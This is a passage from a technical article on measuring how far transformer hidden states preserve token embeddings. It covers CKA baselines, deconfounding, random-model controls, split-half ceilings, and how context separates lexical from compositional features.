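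Position is less of a problem if $X$ contains only rows of the embedding table, since these hold no position vectors. It then mostly adds variance to the hidden states and lowers the score. But some types favour certain positions. For example, capitalised "The" will often come first if every passage starts at the beginning of a sentence. To correct for this, one can subtract the average hidden state at each position before averaging the occurrences of a type. If $X$ includes position vectors, as in Brunner and colleagues' experiment on BERT, shuffling only among tokens at the same position shows how much of the score can come from position alone.

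### Regressing out a confound

Instead of changing the shuffle, one can remove the confound from both spaces. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, did this for networks that receive the same inputs. If two images are similar as pixels, they are likely to be similar in the first layers of any network, even a random one. So Cui and colleagues built a similarity table $K^0$ from the inputs and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's table:

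$$K_{\mathrm{res}}=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They then compared the two remainders. For CKA, they first had to drop the negative eigenvalues, because subtracting one table of dot products from another can leave a table that no set of vectors could produce.

In a demonstration with 20 images, the first layers of two random image classifiers had a CKA of 0.99, while those of a trained classifier and a further-trained copy had a CKA of only 0.95. After the subtraction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the expected order. With so few images, small-sample bias may also have raised the original scores.

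In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than random ones. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs did so under deconfounded CKA. Under ordinary CKA, either none or 28 per cent did, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4 per cent did under either measure.

The aim of comparing a layer with the embedding table, however, is to detect the input similarities, so subtracting the embeddings' own similarity table would remove the effect being measured. $K^0$ should instead describe a confound, such as how close two tokens are in frequency. If the confound is a single number per token, such as log frequency, it is easier to regress every column of $X$ and $Y$ on it and keep the residuals, which are still ordinary vectors. In the frequency example, this would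 reduce the debiased score from about 0.93 to zero.

The original procedure is also useful for comparing two middle layers. If they are similar, subtracting the embeddings' table from both shows whether they share anything that didn't come from the input.

Removing frequency, like removing BERT's outlier dimensions, may remove structure that the layer preserved, so it makes sense to report the scores before and after removal.

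### Untrained models

A layer may also preserve the embeddings because transformers tend to do so, whatever they have learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show how easily one can mistake such an effect for learning. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

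In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, particularly in larger models. However, features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. A random transformer therefore seems to keep token identity easy to read, and this raises the usual scores. The scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, which suggests that consistent embeddings produced much of the apparent success.

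The embedding comparison could use either of two random-model baselines. One randomises the embedding table along with the layers, and the other keeps the trained table and randomises only the layers. The second is more useful here because $X$ stays the same, so any difference in score comes from the layers.

The size of the random weights also matters. At the start of training, layers may add much less to the residual stream than they do later, so the embedding is barely diluted. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and the results were closer to the trained model's than those from its actual starting weights were. Even so, random layers may well score higher than trained ones. This would mean that training made the layers change the embeddings more, so training would not explain the remaining similarity.

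### How much comes from the skip connection

Part of the score comes from the skip connection in both random and trained models. In the evenly spread GPT-2 illustration, the updates are unrelated to the embedding, so the whole true score of 0.08 after layer 6 comes from the skip connection.

In a model that keeps a plain running total, one can estimate this share directly. Subtract the embeddings from the hidden states to get everything the model has added, $U = Y - X$. Then shuffle the rows of $U$ across types, add them back and compute

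$$\mathrm{CKA}_u\big(X,\;X+\pi(U)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the shuffle. Each token keeps its own embedding but gets another token's updates. The table gives the result for three possible layers, assuming many tokens and embeddings that spread evenly over all dimensions.

| What the layers did | Real score | Score with shuffled updates |
|---|---|---|
| Added unrelated updates with 12 times the variance | 0.08 | 0.08 |
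| Erased the embedding and wrote noise of the same variance | 0 | 0.33 |
| Replaced the embedding with a randomly rotated copy | 1 | 0.30 |

If the real score equals the baseline score, the skip connection is enough to explain the similarity. A lower real score suggests that the layers cancelled or covered part of the embedding, and a higher one suggests that they added some of its structure back. This comparison doesn't work for BERT, which rescales the running total after every addition, so the untrained model is the better baseline for BERT.

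### A known answer and a ceiling

While the controls so far detect scores that are too high, a positive control detects scores that are too low by replacing the hidden states with data whose correct score is known. For example, a randomly rotated copy of the embeddings should score exactly 1 on CKA, on RSA with Euclidean distance and on Procrustes. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a coding error or a step that depends on the coordinates, such as standardising each dimension.

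A more demanding test adds independent noise with 12 times the embeddings' variance to the rotated copy. Debiased CKA should then be about 0.08 if the embeddings vary equally in all directions. If the measurement can't distinguish this from zero, a low score for a real layer is weak evidence that the layer has lost the embedding structure.

Neither test checks whether the code extracted the right hidden states. In a model that adds nothing to the token embedding, the vector that enters the first layer should be identical to the token's row in the embedding table. Comparing the two catches rows that are off by one position or an output matrix used by mistake.

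Even a perfect layer may score below 1, because each type's average hidden state depends on the contexts that happen to be in the sample. To measure this, divide the documents into two halves at random and average each type's occurrences separately in each, giving $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Splitting by document matters because two occurrences of "bank" in one article share a topic and would make the halves look too similar. If the remaining context effects are independent between halves and equally large, then for debiased CKA, with enough types,

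$$\mathrm{CKA}_u(X,M)\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}_u(X,Y_1)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{CKA}_u(Y_1,Y_2)}}$$

where $M$ holds the averages one would get from unlimited text. This works because independent context effects drop out of the covariance between the halves but still add to the variance of each.

For example, suppose context adds four times as much variance as the differences between types, this variance is spread evenly, and each type occurs ten times in each half. The two halves would then have a CKA of 0.51, so a layer that preserved the embeddings perfectly on average would score only $\sqrt{0.51}$, or about 0.71. A measured score of 0.50 would correspond to about 0.70 with unlimited text.

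### A procedure for one comparison

The steps below compare an embedding table with one layer of a model that keeps a plain running total.

1. Choose the claim. For geometry, use debiased CKA and neighbour overlap. For linear recovery, use ridge regression tested on held-out types.
2. Collect text from many documents, and drop first tokens and any others with massive activations. Keep types with at least 20 occurrences spread over several documents, and aim for several times as many types as dimensions.
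3. Take $X$ from the input embedding table. Subtract the average hidden state at each position, average the occurrences of each type to get $Y$, and centre both matrices.
4. Check the vector that enters the first layer, then the rotated copy and the diluted copy. Fix any errors before looking at the real score.
5. Compute the real score, along with the variances of the principal components of $X$ and $Y$. If an outlier dimension dominates, report the score with and without it.
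6. Shuffle whole types at least 200 times to get the chance level, then shuffle within frequency bands to see how much frequency explains.
7. Shuffle the updates to estimate the share due to the skip connection. Repeat the measurement with the trained embedding table and random layers whose weights match the trained ones in mean and variance.
8. Split the documents into halves to find the ceiling.
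9. To compare this layer with another, use the same types for both and repeat the comparison on random subsets of them. Draw each subset without replacement, since repeated types would bring back the problem of duplicate rows.
10. Report the real score next to the baselines and the ceiling. A score above the frequency baseline shows that the layer shares more with the embedding table than word frequency. Only a score that also exceeds the one with shuffled updates suggests that the layers did more than pass the embedding along.

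## How context changes the scores, and what they say about lexical and compositional features

A lexical feature is a property of a hidden state that the token itself determines, such as the fact that "Nissan" is a car maker. A compositional feature depends on how the token combines with other tokens, such as whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. Similarity to the embedding table does not reliably show which kind of feature a hidden state contains, because context can lower the score without removing anything lexical, and layers can use other tokens to build a vector that looks like a token embedding.

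### Splitting a hidden state into a type mean and a remainder

With one row per occurrence, we can write the hidden states as $Y = M + R$, where each row of $M$ is the mean hidden state of that token's type and $R$ is what the context adds. In the earlier example, "bank" had the hidden states (9, 1) after "river" and (5, 7) before "loan". Their mean is (7, 4), so the corresponding rows of $R$ are (2, −3) and (−2, 3).

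The remainders of each type add up to zero, and all its occurrences have the same embedding. If $x_w$ is the embedding of type $w$ and $r_i$ the remainder of occurrence $i$, then

$$X^{\mathsf T}R=\sum_{w} x_w\Big(\sum_{i\in w} r_i\Big)^{\mathsf T}=0$$

The embeddings therefore don't covary with the remainder at all, so $Y^{\mathsf T}X = M^{\mathsf T}X$. Putting this into the numerator of CKA, then multiplying and dividing by $\lVert M^{\mathsf T}M\rVert_F$, gives

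$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert M^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,M)\times\frac{\lVert M^{\mathsf T}M\rVert_F}{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

$\mathrm{CKA}(X,M)$ measures how well the type means keep the arrangement of the embeddings. The ratio after it is the factor by which context multiplies that score. By the same argument $M^{\mathsf T}R = 0$, so $Y^{\mathsf T}Y = M^{\mathsf T}M + R^{\mathsf T}R$. Adding $R^{\mathsf T}R$ can't reduce the norm, so the ratio is at most 1 and context can't raise the score.

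The derivation requires $X$ to contain only token embeddings. If $X$ also includes position vectors, as in Brunner and colleagues' experiment on BERT, the positional part of $X$ can covary with the positional part of $R$. The identity is exact for ordinary CKA but only approximate for debiased CKA, because deleting the diagonals removes some of the terms that cancel.

### A perfect copy with context added

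Suppose the type means are an exact copy of the embeddings, so that $\mathrm{CKA}(X,M)$ is 1, and context adds as much variance as the differences between types. If both kinds of variance are spread evenly over the same dimensions, $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ is twice $M^{\mathsf T}M$ and CKA is 0.5. If the types instead fill one half of the dimensions evenly and context fills the other half, $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ has twice as many nonzero diagonal entries as $M^{\mathsf T}M$, all of the same size, so its norm is only $\sqrt2$ times as large. CKA is then 0.71, even though a linear map can recover every embedding exactly by discarding the contextual half.

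The participation ratio, the earlier measure of effective dimensions, covers the general case. Let $s$ be the share of the hidden states' variance that lies between types. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{CKA}(X,M)\times s\times\sqrt{\frac{D_Y}{D_M}}$$

The table shows four layers of width 768. In each one, $s$ is 0.5 and the type means copy the embeddings exactly.

| Where the variance lies | CKA | $R^2$, embeddings from hidden states | $R^2$, hidden states from embeddings |
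|---|---|---|---|
| Types and context evenly over the same 768 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Types in one half, context in the other | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Types over all 768, context in a single direction | 0.04 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Types in ten directions, context over all 768 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

So CKA can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.98 when the lexical content is intact and exactly half the variance comes from context. The $R^2$ in the last column is a better guide to context's share of the variance. No function of the embedding can predict the variance that comes from context, so this $R^2$ is always $s$ times the share of the type means' variance that the embeddings predict.

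Averaging the occurrences of each type removes most of the effect of context. With 20 occurrences per type, the average keeps a twentieth of the contextual variance, and the first layer's CKA rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The gap between single-occurrence and type-average scores is therefore a rough guide to how much context matters, although averaging also changes the weight of common words.

### How much of a hidden state comes from context

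An early estimate suggested that almost everything does. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ran sentences through BERT, GPT-2 and the LSTM-based ELMo, and collected the hidden states of each word that appeared in at least five contexts. The measure was the largest share of a word's variance that a single direction could explain:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

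where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that holds the word's hidden states. Since hidden states of unrelated words also point in similar directions, Ethayarajh subtracted the same share for randomly chosen words. The result was below 5 per cent on average in every layer of all three models, and Ethayarajh concluded that a static vector would be a poor replacement for the hidden states. Without the subtraction, the figure was still below 5 per cent in ELMo and BERT, and around 30 per cent in most layers of GPT-2.

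These figures are hard to use as an estimate of $s$. A few rogue dimensions can dominate such measures, as Timkey and van Schijndel later found for cosine. The calculation also seems to have a problem. Ethayarajh reports an average cosine of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than that. If their vectors have similar lengths, the direction of their mean must account for at least 60 per cent of their squared length, twice the reported 30 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the calculation centred each word's vectors first, as principal component analysis normally does. That would remove the mean, so the result would describe how a word's vectors vary around it, not how much it explains.

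The same work found that "the", "of" and "to" were among the words whose vectors varied most with context, though this finding also relies on cosine and deserves some of the same caution. Because these words are so common, they also have the most weight in a comparison with one row per occurrence.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more direct estimate in *Everyone Was Right*. They studied three Pythia models and three OPT models trained on the smaller BabyLM collection, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 78 English word forms, such as "walk", that occurred as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occurred as both subject and object. Every form appeared at least ten times in each role. They first standardised each dimension.

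| Share of variance at the deepest layer | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word form | 19–36% | 25–38% |
| Grammatical class, the same for all words | 2–3% | 1–3% |
| Word form in a particular class | 3–8% | 2–3% |

The remaining 56 to 72 per cent depended on context. The word form's share fell as the models got larger in both families, for example from 36 to 26 per cent for nouns and verbs in the OPT models. If the variance from word form and the variance from context spread over the dimensions in the same way, a layer with these shares that kept the embeddings' geometry perfectly would have a CKA between 0.19 and 0.38. The word form's share may be higher for a whole vocabulary, because these words are all nouns and verbs, and "walk" differs less from "run" than from a comma.

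Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped hidden states just before the last layer by the next token in the text rather than by the input token. In 13 of 14 models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance lay within these groups. This would be relevant to comparing hidden states with the output matrix, but it doesn't estimate $1-s$, because the states that come before "bank" belong to many different input tokens.

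### Type means also contain context

Averaging over contexts removes the variation between them but keeps their average effect. If "Nissan" usually appears near words about cars, attention may add information from those words to nearly every occurrence, and that information stays in $M$.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to gauge the size of this effect. For each attention head, they measured the average attention from each of the 1,000 most common token types to every other type. They then passed each type's input embedding through the model, using these fixed averages in place of the attention computed on a real text. As a control, they ran each token through the model preceded only by the start-of-text marker. The table shows the average cosine between the predicted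 and actual type means after centring.

| Prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With average attention to other types | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

In Qwen-3-14B, the type means are therefore quite different from what the model computes for a token on its own, and much of the difference comes from the tokens that usually appear around it. So $\mathrm{CKA}(X,M)$ can also fall because of context. Whether to call that part of $M$ lexical is partly a matter of definition, because it is the same for every occurrence of the token but the layers computed it from other tokens.

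Adler and colleagues also say that occurrences lie comparatively close to their type means. This can be consistent with the large contextual shares that Houghton and colleagues found, because vectors that have a large offset in common can be close together relative to their length and still vary more within types than between them.

### Whole words built from single characters

A hidden state can also resemble an embedding that was never in the input. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* tests this by splitting questions into single characters, so that "France" enters the model as six tokens. At each layer, the study compares every hidden state with the rows of the input embedding table and keeps the five best matches. A word token counts as recovered if it is among the five matches for any hidden state in the question. The table gives the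 range over four sets of multiple-choice questions, using the best layer for each.

| Model | Word tokens recovered | Accuracy lost with characters as input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

This count is generous because a long question provides hundreds of chances to match a word. Using only the hidden states of the word's own characters gives slightly lower recovery, but the pattern across layers is the same. Short tokens don't explain the result either. In a separate breakdown by length, the models recovered 82, 39 and 72 per cent of tokens with at least five characters, in the order of the table. However, Gemma uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so some matches in late layers could be predictions of the next token. That is less likely in the early layers, where Gemma already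 recovers most words.

The recovered words come from combining characters. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models. In one example, attention was blocked only among the letters of "France" in a question about the country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" rose to 0.17 and "Berlin" to 0.12. The model still predicted capital cities but no longer strongly favored the capital of France.

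Another experiment removed each word's direction from the hidden states of its characters. This lowered accuracy substantially when the removal started in early layers but made little difference when it started in late layers. However, the removed directions came from the output matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output tables, so for that model the result is weaker evidence about vectors that resemble input embeddings.

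For the last letter of "France", the row of $X$ is the embedding of "e". If the hidden state there comes to resemble the embedding of "France", this counts as a change away from the input in CKA with $X$, even though both embeddings come from the same table. So a hidden state's resemblance to a row of the embedding table doesn't prove that the layers passed a token along unchanged, since here the resemblance comes from combining the letters into a word.

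Ordinary text contains milder cases, since tokenisers split rare words into several pieces. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) finds that when the same prompt is tokenised in different ways, the last hidden states in OLMo-2-7B cluster together but still differ.

### Reading several scores together

Because each measure responds to different changes, a combination of scores rules out more explanations than any single score. The table assumes pure token embeddings, one row per token occurrence, corrections for outliers and sample size, and maps tested on held-out token types. "High" and "low" are relative to the baselines and the ceiling.

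| Matching correlation | CKA | Embeddings from hidden states | Hidden states from embeddings | What the layers may have done | What the pattern excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Changed the embeddings little | A large rotation; a large contextual remainder |
| Near zero | High | High | High | Rotated the embeddings | Lost geometry; a large contextual remainder |
| Any | Low | High | High | Stretched some directions | Lost embeddings; a large contextual remainder |
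| Any | Low | High | Low | Kept the embeddings and added context, or a nonlinear function of the token | Lost embeddings |
| Any | High | High | Low | Kept a few strong directions and added widely spread context | Lost embeddings |
| Any | High | Low | High | Kept the largest directions and dropped the rest | A complete copy; a large contextual remainder |
| Near zero | Low | Low | Low | Erased the embeddings, covered them with context or encoded them nonlinearly | A copy that a linear map can separate from the context |

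The fourth row is probably the easiest to misread. The map from hidden states to embeddings shows that the layer still contains information about the words. Someone who computed only CKA and the matching correlations would see two low scores and might conclude that the layer had replaced this information with information about meaning.

The earlier check against each type's average hidden state can explain a low score in the fourth column. If the score is close to $s$, context accounts for most of the shortfall. If it is far below $s$, the layer has rearranged the types in a way that a linear map can't reproduce. As with the ceiling in the previous section, $s$ has to be estimated from split halves of the text or from many occurrences of each type.

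### What would count as evidence of composition

Every pattern in the table can occur in a layer without compositional features. Suppose we switch off attention, so that each layer only applies its feed-forward part to each token separately. The hidden states are then functions of the token alone, and $R$ is zero. If these functions are sufficiently nonlinear, all four scores could still be close to zero. A low score therefore can't establish composition, and neither can a failure to decode the token. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on several sentence-level tasks was also worse at the middle depths where tokens were hardest to identify.

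A large remainder isn't enough to show composition either. If attention adds a copy of the vector for "river" to the vector for "bank", the hidden state changes with context but holds only the lexical features of the two words. Evidence of composition needs an effect beyond the separate effects of the token and its context. For example, suppose one coordinate rises by 2 when "walk" is a verb instead of a noun. If it also rises by 2 for "run", the effects of the word and its part of speech just add together. If it rises by 5 for "run", the effect of part of speech depends on the word, which statisticians call an interaction.

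Houghton and colleagues measured this directly. They averaged the hidden states of each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$ and split the average into four parts:

$$M[i,c]=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ the effect of the word, $\beta$ the effect of the class and $\gamma$ the interaction. Noise from a limited number of contexts would look like an interaction, so they computed each part separately on two halves of the data and counted only the variation that both halves shared. At the embedding layer, $\gamma$ made up less than 1 per cent of the variation between these averages. At the deepest layer, it made up 10 to 24 per cent for nouns and verbs and 5 to 9 per cent for subjects and objects.

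They then removed the direction that separates the two classes for all words, and trained a classifier for each word to tell its uses apart. In the largest Pythia model, these classifiers were right 94 per cent of the time for noun versus verb and 84 per cent for subject versus object, compared with about 50 per cent after shuffling the labels.

Such a classifier might only be detecting the neighbouring words, since "the" tends to come before nouns and "to" before verbs. To check this, Houghton and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the one before it, using a map trained on other words. The prediction accounted for only 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction at the deepest layer, and a small neural network did hardly better. Simple carry-over from the preceding position is therefore an unlikely explanation, though information could also come from further back.

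The presence of an interaction doesn't by itself show that a model uses it, because nonlinear layers can produce some interaction as a by-product. When small artificial networks were trained on a language with no interaction, those with a nonlinear activation function still showed an interaction in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Its median share was only 0.6 per cent in the widest networks, far below the language models' figures, so the size of an interaction matters as well as its presence.

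That requires an intervention. Adler and colleagues replaced the attention output at the 1,000 most common token types in Pythia models with an average that depends on which tokens came before but not on their order. This barely hurt the models' performance in the first hundred or so training steps, although they were already learning fast. The harm began to grow soon afterwards, at about the same step in models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and kept growing for the rest of training. Trained models therefore depend on attention that responds to the particular context. But this includes attention that copies earlier text or tracks position, so the result doesn't identify any one compositional feature. The experiment with "France" is narrower but more specific, because it interrupts the combination of six known letters and changes the answer as one would expect if the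 model had lost that word.
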